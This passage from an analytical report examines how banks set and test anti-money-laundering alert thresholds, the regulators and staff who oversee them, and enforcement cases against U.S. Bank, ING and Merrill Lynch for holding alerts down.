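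The bank also has a motive to be lenient, because every missed case its reviewers find is evidence against its threshold and may oblige it to file a late report. Reviewers who know that an event never raised an alert may expect it to be innocent. Mixing the sampled events with ordinary alerts, without telling reviewers which are which, would reduce this problem. Other reviewers may report anything doubtful to protect themselves, which would inflate the number of misses.

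A bank may sample customers instead of events, because an investigator who has opened a shop's file can read five of its events almost as quickly as one. But a shop's events tend to be all suspicious or all innocent, so five events from each of 100 shops give less information than 500 independent events. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of events per customer and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With five events per shop and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 events are equivalent to about 167 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 1% to 7%, or 400 to 2,800 missed reports.

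Drawing events at random from the whole band avoids this for last year's total, but it doesn't make last year a reliable guide to next year. If most of the 15 finds came from one laundering ring, the rate may fall sharply when that ring moves on, or double when another arrives.

### What SAR yield can justify

Below-the-line tests cost money, but every bank already has a cheaper measure in SAR yield, the share of reviewed events that lead to a SAR. In the example above, the yield just over the threshold was 10%. If none of 200 reviewed events there had led to a SAR, the rule of three would have put the rate below 1.5%, and the bank would have had a fair case for raising the threshold a little. Banks can also use yield to find a rule that produces only false alarms, or a segment whose threshold is much less productive than another's.

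Like precision, though, yield gives no information about the events that nobody reviewed. The yield of all alerts together also can't determine where to set the threshold, because that depends on the alerts near the threshold.

A SAR is also a poor proxy for a crime. *AMLgentex* (2025), a project that generates realistic data for laundering research, notes that a reported transaction is not a confirmed case, that banks rarely learn of convictions promptly, if at all, and that investigators sometimes close cases wrongly. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of insurance claims, counted a claim as laundering if the insurer had denied it and filed a report. The insurer reached these conclusions after limited investigations, without systematic feedback from the authorities, and the strength of the evidence varied between cases.

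The share of crimes that anyone confirms may be small. In the simulated payments of *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5% of the criminal ones ever received a confirmed label, and the more evasive schemes were about half as likely to receive one as the standard schemes. These rates were design choices, so they don't show what happens at a real bank. But real banks plausibly have a bias in the same direction, in which case a monitor tuned to confirmed cases will be fitted too heavily to the less evasive schemes.

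The worst problem is circularity. Most of a bank's past SARs began as alerts from the old threshold, so if the bank tests that threshold against those SARs, it will seem to have missed almost nothing. Suppose the bank considers moving from $30,000 to $35,000 and finds that the higher threshold would have kept 96% of last year's SARs. If it makes the move, next year's SARs will all come from totals above $35,000, and a move to $40,000 may again keep 96% of them. After five such moves, the bank has kept about 82% of the reports it started with, although it measured 96% each time. The tests also leave out any activity below the original $30,000 threshold.

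*Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a review, gives the condition under which past alerts can teach a model to raise new ones. Write *y* = 1 for a customer who is laundering, *s* = 1 for a customer whom the bank has flagged, and **x** for what the bank knows about the customer. One requirement is that

*P*(*s* = 1 | **x**) > 0 wherever *P*(*y* = 1 | **x**) > 0.

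Every kind of customer who might be a launderer must have had some chance of being flagged. A fixed threshold breaks this condition because customers below it have no chance of an alert from that rule. Randomly sampling customers below the threshold restores the condition. The review also describes a study that trained a model on 750 reported transactions, about 16,200 that had been flagged and dismissed, and about 16,200 that had never been flagged. Including the never-flagged transactions improved the model.

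The Wolfsberg Group argues instead that many past suspicious activity reports (SARs) came from crude rules and were of little use, so a new monitor need not detect everything that the old one did. It has a point, since requiring a new monitor to reproduce every old SAR would preserve the old mistakes. Wolfsberg Group (2024) had already said that the growing volume of SARs was not producing proportionate results. The group also objects to running both systems side by side for a set period, which it considers a holdover from when testing tools were worse.

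But the group's members would save money if supervisors accepted this, and "low quality" is a convenient label for any report the new system misses. The Wolfsberg Group does accept that a bank which rates its SARs should examine the quality of those that only the old system found. The bank can do this on historical data without a long parallel run. The results would be more convincing if the raters did not know which system had missed each report.

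### Machine-learned scores and ranked alerts

A machine-learned monitor combines many facts about a customer into one score, instead of comparing a cash total with a fixed amount. Banks use these scores to raise alerts or to rank alerts from simpler rules. ACIP lists alert ranking among the methods that have entered everyday use since 2018. The Dutch Banking Association (2023) calls models that rank alerts "triage models", and notes that they can also put an alert into "hibernation", which leaves it unreviewed for the time being. A triage model's cut-off therefore needs the same tests as the alert threshold. DNB advises checking a random sample of the alerts that software closes automatically, and treating a relatively large number of such closures as a possible sign of a bad model.

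*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review, cites a 2020 test of a model at DNB Bank in Norway (not the Dutch central bank, also known as DNB). The model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Whether that result is good enough depends on the 20% it missed and on how many other suspicious cases nobody had identified.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports more recent results from live use. Its system looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts, and writes an explanation of each alert. For one month, it sent alerts to a team of three analysts. Compared with the old rules, monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302 and the yield rose from 61% to over 89%. Useful alerts therefore rose from about 129 to about 269, while false alarms fell from about 82 to about 33.

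Changing the threshold on the old rules could not be expected to do that. Still, one month is a short trial, and the yield doesn't show how many mules both systems missed. The analysts also read the system's explanations of why each customer looked suspicious, which may have made them more likely to agree. A test in which some analysts saw the alerts without the explanations would show whether they did.

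A score still needs a threshold, and researchers choose it in several ways. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compares two. One picks the threshold that catches the most laundering while keeping precision at 90% or higher. The other allows a fixed number of alerts per 10,000 transactions, which is the capacity rule again. The precision rule doesn't ensure that a monitor catches much laundering. About 0.12% of the paper's test transactions were laundering, so a million transactions at that rate would include about 1,200 cases. If a monitor raised ten alerts on that million and nine were correct, it would meet the 90% standard but miss more than 99% of the laundering.

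*Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) applies two thresholds to one score. The method classifies accounts below the lower threshold as innocent and those above the higher one as likely launderers. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of mistakes among the accounts it classifies. A mistake among the cleared accounts is a missed launderer, so the bank has to decide in advance how many such mistakes it will tolerate. The Wolfsberg Group likewise says that banks must explain and agree on how likely a model is to miss suspicious activity, and treats this as the equivalent of below-the-line testing. Agreeing on a miss rate is useful, but the bank still has to review events below the threshold to check whether the model meets it.

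Researchers often judge a ranking by its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful event scores higher than a random harmless one. AUROC averages over the whole list, but reviewers read only the top. *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?* (2026) reports that two models with the same AUROC can send reviewers to quite different people. The paper used public cryptocurrency data to build two review queues, one by scoring transactions and adding up the results for each address, the other by scoring addresses directly. Only 5.1% of the addresses in either queue were in both, which for two queues of 100 would mean about ten shared addresses. *DOiT* (2026) similarly reports that a better ranking of money flows can come with a worse choice of accounts to review. A bank should therefore test the queue its reviewers will read.

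Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date. According to *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026), the best threshold depends on the distribution of scores, how common crime is, and the relative costs of misses and false alarms. If any of these changes, the best threshold moves, even when the model stays the same and its AUROC remains high. A bank that checks only the AUROC would not notice the change, but it would if it sampled new cases from above and below the threshold often enough.

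## Who approves and inspects thresholds in banks

Suppose the reviewers at the invented bank have fallen behind, and their manager asks to raise the cash threshold for small shops from $30,000 to $32,500. The change would remove about 6,000 alerts a year and save $300,000 at $50 a review. But in the bank's own test, one in ten of the alerts just above the threshold deserved a report, so the bank would file about 600 fewer reports a year.

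At a large US bank, several people would handle this request before it took effect, and others would inspect it afterwards. The arrangement described below is typical, though titles and powers differ between banks.

| Who | May decide | Must record | Power to stop the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | How to test the new threshold | Data, method and results | None |
| Model owner, the manager responsible for the monitor | Whether to propose the change | The reason for it and its known limits | Can refuse to propose it |
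| Compliance officer | Whether to adopt it | The approval, and why the threshold suits the bank's risks | Veto, unless senior management can approve it instead |
| Independent validator | Whether the method and data are sound | Faults found and corrections needed | Depends on the bank's policy |
| Internal auditor | What to inspect afterwards | Whether the others followed the policy | None, but reports to the board |
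| Board | The budget, and how much risk to accept | Minutes of its decisions | Full, but it rarely sees a single threshold |
| Examiner | Whether the bank's process is adequate | Findings and the accounts sampled | Normally none in advance, but can demand corrections |

FFIEC expects a threshold change to have "the approval of the BSA compliance officer or senior management". Because either approval is enough, a senior manager responsible for costs could approve a change that the compliance officer had refused. A bank can prevent this in its own policies, which should define who has authority over thresholds. FFIEC also expects the bank to limit access to the monitoring system. Otherwise, an analyst could change a threshold without approval.

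Even a formal veto works only if executives respect it. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes an agreement between prosecutors and EagleBank, where the chief executive and the chief credit officer had repeatedly overridden compliance staff who tried to close accounts used for fraud. The case wasn't about thresholds, but if compliance staff can't close an account used for fraud, they are unlikely to win a dispute over a $2,500 difference in a cash rule's threshold.

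The validator's power is less clear. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for "effective challenge" from people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed, but it doesn't give them a veto. The guidance also lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is finished, with closer attention to the model's limits. A manager could easily describe a backlog as an urgent need.

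Banks often describe their controls as three lines of defence: the business units, the risk and compliance staff who check them, and internal audit. But the compliance department often runs the transaction monitor itself. It is then responsible for the threshold it would otherwise check, so the bank has to rely on separate validators and auditors.

The board may never learn how much suspicious activity goes unreported after the change. US rules require a bank to notify its board, or a committee of the board, of the suspicious activity reports (SARs) it has filed. If the invented bank raised its threshold, the directors would see 600 fewer reports and might conclude that suspicious activity had fallen.

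### What examiners look for

US regulators mostly review a bank's method for choosing thresholds and do not set the thresholds themselves. FFIEC leaves it to management to choose thresholds, document them and explain why they suit the bank's risks. It has examiners check whether the criteria are reasonable, whether someone independent has validated the programming and whether the bank controls access and changes. These checks would not establish whether $30,000 or $32,500 was the right threshold for the invented bank.

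One instruction comes close to the manager's request: the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". The word "solely" would let the manager add that $32,500 also matches a new percentile, so that staffing is no longer the only reason. An examiner would then have to judge whether the second reason was genuine, which would be much easier if the bank had kept the original request.

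Examiners also test the monitor themselves by choosing some customers and looking for unusual activity in two or three months of their account statements. If they find any, they check whether the monitor detected it and, if it didn't, look for the cause, such as a badly chosen filter. This resembles below-the-line testing, except that the examiner has no stake in the threshold.

The test is unlikely to reveal a change this small. Suppose the 600 lost reports concern 600 different shops and are spread evenly over the year, so that about 150 fall within any three months. If an examiner read three months of statements from 60 of the bank's 41,000 small shops, chosen at random, the chance of including any of those 150 would be about 20%. Examiners can improve those odds by sampling riskier customers, as their manual suggests, but they would still do better to read the bank's file on the change.

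These instructions have changed little. FFIEC's *BSA/AML Examination Manual Change History Log* (2026) records that the February 2026 revision of the section on suspicious activity removed references to reputation risk. The agencies plan another update to reflect the answers they published in October 2025, but the Federal Reserve says those answers did not change the law or create new supervisory expectations.

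### New York's annual certificate

New York made some of these expectations binding in Part 504 of its banking regulations, which took effect in January 2017. The rule applies to state-chartered banks, state-licensed branches of foreign banks, check cashers and money transmitters, but not to nationally chartered banks. *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, from the state's financial regulator (NYDFS), marks the changes between the December 2015 proposal and the final rule of June 2016.

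The final rule requires thresholds designed to detect possible laundering, tests before and after launch, and continuing analysis of whether the thresholds are still relevant. The bank must also document its thresholds and assumptions in an easily understood form, and have policies to control, report and audit changes. By April 15 each year, the board or senior officers must confirm that, to the best of their knowledge, the programme complied during the previous year. The bank must keep the supporting records for five years. According to Arnold & Porter's *NYDFS Issues FAQs on Its New AML Regulation* (2017), the regulator was asked whether an institution that didn't yet comply could certify, and replied that it expected full compliance.

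The proposal would have gone further by barring a bank from changing its monitoring programme because it "does not have the resources to review the number of alerts", as quoted in Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NYDFS Proposes New AML Sanctions Programs* (2015). It would also have barred changes made to avoid or minimise filing SARs. At the invented bank, the manager's stated reason would have been enough to make the change unlawful.

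The final rule dropped the proposed ban on changes made for lack of staff. It replaced the whole paragraph with a duty to document any areas, systems or processes that the bank has identified as needing material improvement, along with its plans to fix them, and to keep that record available for inspection. The rule still requires adequate funding and thresholds designed to detect laundering, so a bank can't defend an inadequate programme by saying it ran out of money. But the regulator now has to show that the programme was inadequate, whereas under the proposal it would only have had to show that the bank made the change for lack of staff.

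Commentators disagreed about how much the rule had changed. Recor (2021), in *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations*, saw very little difference between the two versions. *NYDFS Issues AML Sanctions* (2016) also found them largely alike, but pointed to several phrases that made the final rule more flexible, such as "reasonably designed". The consultancy CRISIL noted that the final rule was more lenient about tuning a monitor to manage the number of alerts, and on thresholds it was right. The change was probably a concession to the industry. Crowell & Moring's *NYDFS Requires Board or Senior Officers to Certify AML and Sanctions Compliance* reports strong criticism from financial institutions and says the revisions appear intended to answer it.

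The banks had a reasonable case against the ban. Tuning often reduces work, and a bank that dropped a useless rule might have had to prove that staffing played no part. A ban based on motive also encourages people to write down a different motive. But the replacement applies only to problems the bank has identified, so a bank that never samples below its threshold may have nothing to document.

The final rule also changed who is responsible for the certificate. The proposal required the chief compliance officer to sign it, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Nixon Peabody discusses New York State Proposed Rule Regulating Transaction Monitoring* (2016) raised the possibility of criminal liability for these officers if a certificate was false or merely incorrect. The final rule dropped the sentence on criminal penalties, though it preserved the regulator's powers under other laws, and it let the board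 sign instead. Directors control the budget, so it makes sense for them to answer for its effects. But a bank may still have a senior officer responsible for compliance sign, and that officer might have asked for more reviewers and been refused.

The UK relies more on a named individual. Its Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require firms whose size and nature justify it to make one board member or senior manager responsible for compliance and to establish an independent audit function. A New York bank that submits a board resolution spreads that responsibility across all its directors. Neither system specifies what a bank's alert thresholds should be.

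### Model-risk guidance from 2011 to 2026

For fifteen years, US banks also had guidance on the risks of using models of any kind, including those that score borrowers. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The guidance covered how to develop, use, validate and govern models, according to Management Solutions' *SR 26-2 Revised Guide on MRM* (2026).

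In April 2021, the agencies issued a statement applying this guidance to the systems that banks use to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. Banks could therefore be asked the same questions about a transaction monitor as about a credit model: whether its design made sense, whether its output matched real outcomes, and who had checked it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers relied heavily on the earlier framework.

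The agencies have since loosened this guidance. In 2025, the OCC told community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance and the 2021 statement, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. Sullivan & Cromwell's *OCC, Federal Reserve, and FDIC Adopt Principles-Based Revisions to Guidance* (2026) describes the replacement as more flexible and principles-based. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

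Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the new guidance. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, but an examiner who objects to a threshold will need a basis other than the guidance.

The new definition of a model may also exclude many alert rules, because it leaves out deterministic processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. The cash rule adds up deposits and compares the total with a fixed amount, so the invented bank could plausibly argue that the rule isn't a model. A validator could reply that the bank used a percentile to set the $30,000 threshold and tested it by sampling, which makes the rule's design partly statistical. A machine-learned score would normally count as a model, and the Federal Reserve treats models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements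 as generally riskier than others.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and rapidly evolving. It would not cover a language model that a bank used to decide which alerts a person should read, although the agencies still expect the bank to work out suitable controls. In April 2026, the agencies said they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

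The new guidance also says that good validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* interprets this as less emphasis on strict organisational independence. A validator whose own department would keep the $300,000 saving has a reason to be less careful, though a careful colleague may well do better work than a careless outsider. The guidance does mention conflicts of interest between model developers and validators, and the examiners' manual still calls for independent validation of transaction monitors.

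### The order against Bank of America

After a failure, a regulator can be much more demanding. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) against Bank of America, issued that December, found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for escalating alerts to case investigations. These thresholds can keep suspicious activity from an investigator even if the first monitor has flagged it. The order also found that the bank had put too few resources into the investigations. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

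The order requires a documented method for setting and adjusting thresholds, regular tests of whether they suit the bank's customers and products, and periodic independent validation. After each validation, the board must receive a written report of every case where a faulty threshold, rule or data feed kept potentially suspicious activity from being reviewed further. The report must also cover the corrections and the tests that confirm they worked. Under an order like this, the directors of the invented bank would be much more likely to hear about the 600 lost reports.

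The bank must also identify activity its automated systems don't examine and find a way to check it manually. For each decision not to file a SAR, it must document the key facts, which the general rules don't require.

One outside consultant validates the monitoring system, and another looks back at past activity for reports that the bank should have filed. The bank proposes both consultants and the scope of their work, but can't proceed until the OCC says it has no objection. The consultants must send their reports, including drafts, directly to the examiner at the same time as to the bank. This makes it harder for the bank to get a finding softened before the regulator sees it. If the bank refuses to file a report that the look-back consultant recommends, the consultant must list the case and the bank's reasons. The OCC can widen the look-back at its sole discretion.

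Several articles of the order apply to the people who control the budget. A board committee, with a majority of outside directors, must meet at least quarterly to oversee the bank's compliance with the order. The compliance officer must have enough independence, authority and resources, and must give the board and the examiner a written assessment of staffing at least once a year. The board must also include compliance in the performance evaluations of senior managers and business managers, so a manager who saves money by understaffing investigations should face some personal consequence.

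Even so, the order does not specify any threshold values. The OCC can reject the bank's plan, its consultants and the scope of their work, but the bank chooses the values. The bank is in compliance only once the OCC has verified that the corrections are effective and have been in place long enough to show that they last.

The order cites the 2011 guidance and the 2021 statement, along with anything that later replaces them, so its citations now include the 2026 guidance, which isn't enforceable. But the order itself sets out the duties on thresholds, validation and board reports, so those duties remain binding while the order is in force.

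US examination reports are confidential, so public orders are among the few ways other banks can learn in detail what examiners found wrong. In Singapore, the central bank's 2018 guidance shared its inspection findings with all banks, and a bank there could compare its thresholds and tests with the inspectors' expectations before it had a failure of its own.

### Treasury's proposed reform

On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes that would make it harder for an examiner to act against a threshold. The proposed rules distinguish between establishing a programme and maintaining it. According to Gibson Dunn, regulators could act on a failure to maintain a programme only if the failure was "significant or systemic". Raising a threshold in an existing programme looks like maintenance, so an examiner who objected to the invented bank's change would probably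 have to argue that 600 lost reports a year are significant.

Banking regulators would also have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice, and a chance to comment, before formally finding a deficiency or violation. This might make decisions more consistent between agencies but also delay them somewhat. The finding against Bank of America could probably still have gone ahead, since the OCC had already called the failure systemic.

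The part of the rule that matters most for alert thresholds covers how banks allocate resources. FinCEN says the rule does not contemplate "regulatory second-guessing" of a bank's reasonable decisions about this. A manager with a backlog of alerts could argue that raising the threshold was such a decision. Whether regulators agreed would depend on what they accepted as reasonable, especially whether they expected the bank to have estimated the harm it would miss.

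The OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator joined the April proposal, and the Federal Reserve followed with a matching one on July 7. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), published on October 26, the Federal Reserve's version would focus supervision on significant or systemic failures rather than isolated or technical ones. The rules were still proposals at that date. The reform has since grown. The FDIC (2026) announced on November 17 that FinCEN had proposed changes to banks' customer checks, with 60 days for comment after publication.

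Another FinCEN proposal could make it riskier to raise a threshold improperly. Whistleblowers whose information led to penalties of more than $1 million could receive up to 30% of the money collected, and their employers could not retaliate against them. Compliance and audit staff would qualify after waiting 120 days. An analyst who was overruled after recording the likely loss of 600 reports would have a reason to keep a copy of the test and, if the change broke the law, perhaps to take it to the Treasury.

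### Paperwork and defensive alerts

Banks complain that supervision of this kind produces files and unnecessary alerts instead of catching criminals. *Suspicious Activity Governance*, by Doeren Mayhew, a firm that tests compliance programmes at banks and credit unions, gives the complaint some support. It says that looser federal rules will change daily practice only if examiners go along with them. In the firm's experience, examination reports repeatedly treat a lack of evidence that a bank kept monitoring after filing a suspicious activity report as a possible failure in itself. A bank that expects this criticism will keep producing the evidence even if the rules are loosened.

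The people who approve thresholds may also act defensively. If a compliance officer could lose a job over one missed launderer but suffers nothing for a thousand wasted reviews, approving a low threshold is safer for the officer. Up to a point, this usefully counteracts the bank's incentive to save money, but the two pressures won't necessarily balance at a sensible threshold.

There are good reasons to give banks latitude in setting thresholds. A single national threshold could not suit both a supermarket and a nail salon, and launderers would soon learn what it was. Staff who stop reading unproductive alerts can spend more time on riskier customers. The FFIEC accepts that a bank cannot detect every illicit transaction. It tells examiners not to criticise a bank that followed its procedures and decided against filing a suspicious activity report, unless the failure to file was significant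 or there is evidence of bad faith.

A bank with latitude to set its own thresholds still needs to keep records, because a missed event leaves little other evidence. An examiner with 60 sets of statements will probably not find any of the 600 lost reports, but could find an estimate of the loss on one page of the bank's test results. That page is far more useful than a long file showing that everybody signed in the right order. It would also help the examiner judge whether the bank had used its resources reasonably. If the bank spent the $300,000 on work that was likely to produce more than 600 equally useful reports, it would have a strong defence for raising the threshold. A bank that kept the money would have to explain why the lost reports were not worth $500 each.

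## Cases in which banks held alerts down

Enforcement cases describe how several banks held alerts down for years. U.S. Bank and the Dutch bank ING limited the number of alerts to fit their staffing. Merrill Lynch kept a threshold after its own samples gave evidence against it, and TD Bank left most of its payments unmonitored.

### U.S. Bank's 500 alerts a month

In 2004, U.S. Bank began monitoring transactions with a commercial program called SearchSpace. Its "Security Blanket" component scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set it to raise a fixed number of alerts a month, however high the scores were. This is the capacity rule, and the bank tightened it even as its business grew, cutting the number from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. This account comes from the *Statement of Facts* of the U.S. Attorney's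 Office for the Southern District of New York, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate in a February 2018 deferred prosecution agreement.

In its memoranda, the bank usually justified the cuts as a way to free investigators for its "Queries", 22 fixed rules that were more likely to find suspicious activity. This justification has some merit. A consultant later estimated that a limit of 1,000 instead of 500 between April 2006 and December 2008 would have led to 561 more SARs, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Complaint* (2018). The bank would have read up to 16,500 more alerts over those 33 months, so about 3.4% of them would have led to a report, close to the 4% average at the nineteen large banks described earlier. U.S. Bank could have defended the cut if it had read everything its Queries found, but it also capped the six Queries that usually produced the most alerts.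 The minutes of its tuning meetings contain no reason for those caps.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes two other practices that kept alerts from investigators. After an account raised an alert, the Queries could not raise another on it for 90 days, even if the first had led to a SAR. The rule hid some of the customers the bank had most reason to watch. A review of only three Queries concluded that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. For wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate through a "triage" process that had no written procedure. In June 2013, the wire rules flagged more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100.

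U.S. Bank had too few investigators to review many more alerts. It employed 25 to 30 for much of the period, and 32 in 2012, when it held over $340 billion in assets. Competitors were hiring them away because the bank paid less than the market rate. In July 2010, staff proposed opening an alert whenever the bank received a subpoena or similar legal demand about a customer, which they expected to add 340 alerts a month. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer replied that this was not practical until there were people to review them. The bank shelved the proposal, although these demands were among the easiest signs of crime for it to find, because law enforcement had already done the investigating.

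### Tests that kept finding missed reports

U.S. Bank knew its caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity because, from at least 2007, it did below-the-line testing on several Queries, which meant reviewing activity just below the alert threshold. On December 1, 2009, the anti-money-laundering officer wrote to the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". He projected that the bank would file 47% more suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2009 than in 2007 and receive 123% more inquiries from law enforcement, with only 15.6% more staff. Investigators had also read 47 items just below the alert threshold, and 17 of them had led to a SAR.

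The memo gives that rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. The sample was small, so the true rate could have been from about 23% to 51%. Even 23% is nearly six times the 4% that large banks averaged on alerts they did read. The officer warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" for reviewing more alerts, and he asked for a meeting about staffing. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, no one answered the request. He sent a similar memo in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators.

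The results had not improved by November 2011, when the employee who ran the tests reported that, over the previous year, between 30% and 80% of the sampled items had led to a SAR on the four Queries he tested. Members of the tuning committee wanted to lower the thresholds but had nobody to review the extra alerts. The bank stopped testing in about April 2012.

The employee who wrote the committee's minutes gave as the reason that a "majority" of the customers found by the tests would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. Prosecutors called this reason pretextual. The analysis behind it used a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed, and did not account for how long the others would wait. He deliberately left out the main reason, which was that the tests kept finding missed reports and the bank lacked the resources to respond. He knew that the bank's regulator,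 the OCC, could ask for the minutes.

### What the bank told its examiner

The OCC's examiner had repeatedly warned U.S. Bank against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. Documents the bank gave the OCC in 2008 and 2010 showed monthly alert targets and some results of below-the-line tests. The OCC therefore had figures it should have questioned years before it acted. But bank officials did not disclose that resources had determined the caps, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. The officer who had written the 2009 warning later described the programme as using "smoke and mirrors" to deceive the OCC.

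The bank replaced him in 2012 and also hired a new chief compliance officer. The former compliance chief, by then in a more senior job, still oversaw the programme. He discouraged the newcomers from lifting the caps, telling them the OCC knew about the practice. When they prepared a presentation for the chief executive in 2013, he removed its references to alert caps.

The new anti-money-laundering officer had already ordered an end to the limit on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013, the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds, chosen to reproduce the old limit of 500. The monthly count then ranged from 380 to 610. An inspector who asked only whether a cap existed would have received a reassuring answer, and would have had to ask how the thresholds were chosen to discover the problem.

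In early 2014, a new OCC examiner who had once worked at U.S. Bank found evidence that the bank was restricting alerts. Bank staff gave incomplete answers for several months. Eventually the new anti-money-laundering officer and the OCC each took their concerns to the bank's new chief risk officer, who had outside lawyers investigate.

### The look-back and the penalties

Under a 2015 order from the OCC, U.S. Bank reviewed past transactions and filed the suspicious activity reports (SARs) it had missed. The review produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 SARs, covering about $719 million in transactions. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the SARs, covering more than $318 million, to the suppression of alerts. The others came mostly from failures to monitor certain money transfers and high-risk customers.

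About 9% of the look-back alerts led to a suspicious activity report (SAR), far below the 30% to 80% in the bank's own tests. These figures don't conflict, because the tests sampled only items just below the threshold, while the look-back went further below it and covered other kinds of activity.

The look-back also covered only a few six-month periods, although the caps had lasted at least five years. Its first part, on alert limits, produced 987 SARs. If every half-year had been similar, the bank would have failed to file nearly 10,000 SARs in five years. This estimate is crude because the bank's size and the amount of crime both changed over that time.

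U.S. Bank and its parent paid a total of $613 million. The parent forfeited $453 million, the OCC imposed a $75 million penalty and FinCEN's agreement added $70 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. The Federal Reserve fined the parent another $15 million. FinCEN had set its penalty at $185 million but agreed to count the forfeiture towards it. In justifying the amount, FinCEN noted that it had already told the industry it considered capping alerts based on staffing levels reckless.

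FinCEN later imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer. FinCEN said that he had received the "dangerously thin" memos, that two subordinates had told him the caps made the system inadequate, and that he had not done enough in response. A personal penalty is one way to hold executives accountable for a threshold whose consequences may appear only after they have left. But the bank itself was not penalized until 2018, thirteen years after an internal document had called the staff-based limits a "risk item."

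In its complaint, the Treasury asked the court to make U.S. Bank meet with FinCEN once a year for two years. At each meeting, the bank would have to explain why its resources were sufficient and identify the independent tests it had run on its monitor and its handling of alerts. This remedy bears most directly on review budgets, and it cost almost nothing. If such a meeting had taken place in 2012, the bank would have had to explain why it had just stopped testing, or lie about it.

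### ING's three alerts a day

ING had the same kind of cap, but much lower. Its Dutch business had almost 9 million account holders and processed about 340 million payments a month. For several categories of suspicious activity, its monitor stopped after three alerts a day. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation Houston* (2018) found that ING had largely based these limits on how many staff it had to read the alerts. Employees called the practice "capping" or "topping". One internal recommendation was to choose settings that would "top off" the surplus of alerts to reduce the workload, and someone had commented that ING was already doing this.

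ING filled its three places a day by ranking each payment as a multiple of the account's usual payment size, regardless of the amount of money involved. In an example from prosecutors, a €10,000 payment from an account that normally handles €100 payments has a multiple of 100. It therefore ranks above a €99 million payment from an account that normally handles €1 million payments, which has a multiple of 99. A low cap makes any fault in the ranking much more serious, because an event that comes fourth gets no review.

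According to an internal memo, ING had for years "only monitored the tip of the iceberg" without taking samples of the remaining alerts. Unlike U.S. Bank, ING could not easily check the suppressed alerts afterwards. Its monitor had kept no results for them, so the bank would have had to reload hundreds of millions of old transactions. Prosecutors concluded that ING had missed a significant number of signals but had essentially no way left to determine how many.

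Raising the cap would not have fixed everything, because ING had too few reviewers and they often lacked the knowledge for the job. One company in Curaçao, which prosecutors say laundered money for others, received about €150 million through an ING account. The monitor raised 49 alerts on it between 2010 and 2013, and staff dismissed all of them almost without investigation. ING filed its first report more than three years after the first alert. If the monitor had raised more alerts, staff might just have dismissed more of them hastily.

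The Dutch central bank had warned ING several times, but the criminal investigation began only after police found that suspects in other cases banked there. ING settled for €775 million in September 2018. Of this, €675 million was a fine and €100 million was the money ING had saved on compliance staff, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ING pays 775 million due to serious shortcomings in money laundering prevention* (2018). The Service prosecuted no individuals because responsibility was spread across three divisions and it had no proof that anyone had deliberately directed the offences.

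Authorities rarely estimate how much a bank saved, but the estimate in this case allows a rough calculation. A bank that saves €100 million and pays €775 million if caught comes out ahead on average when the chance of getting caught is below about 13%. Including repair costs and damage to the bank's reputation would lower that figure. Even so, a settlement this large might not deter a bank that thought its caps were unlikely to be found.

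### Merrill Lynch's score of 20

Merrill Lynch, a broker owned by Bank of America, relied on its parent's monitoring system. The system collected related warning signs into groups and gave each group a risk score. Groups that scored 20 or more went to investigators. The rest stayed in the system in case new signs raised their scores. If a group had not reached 20 after 13 months, the system retired its oldest signs without an investigation.

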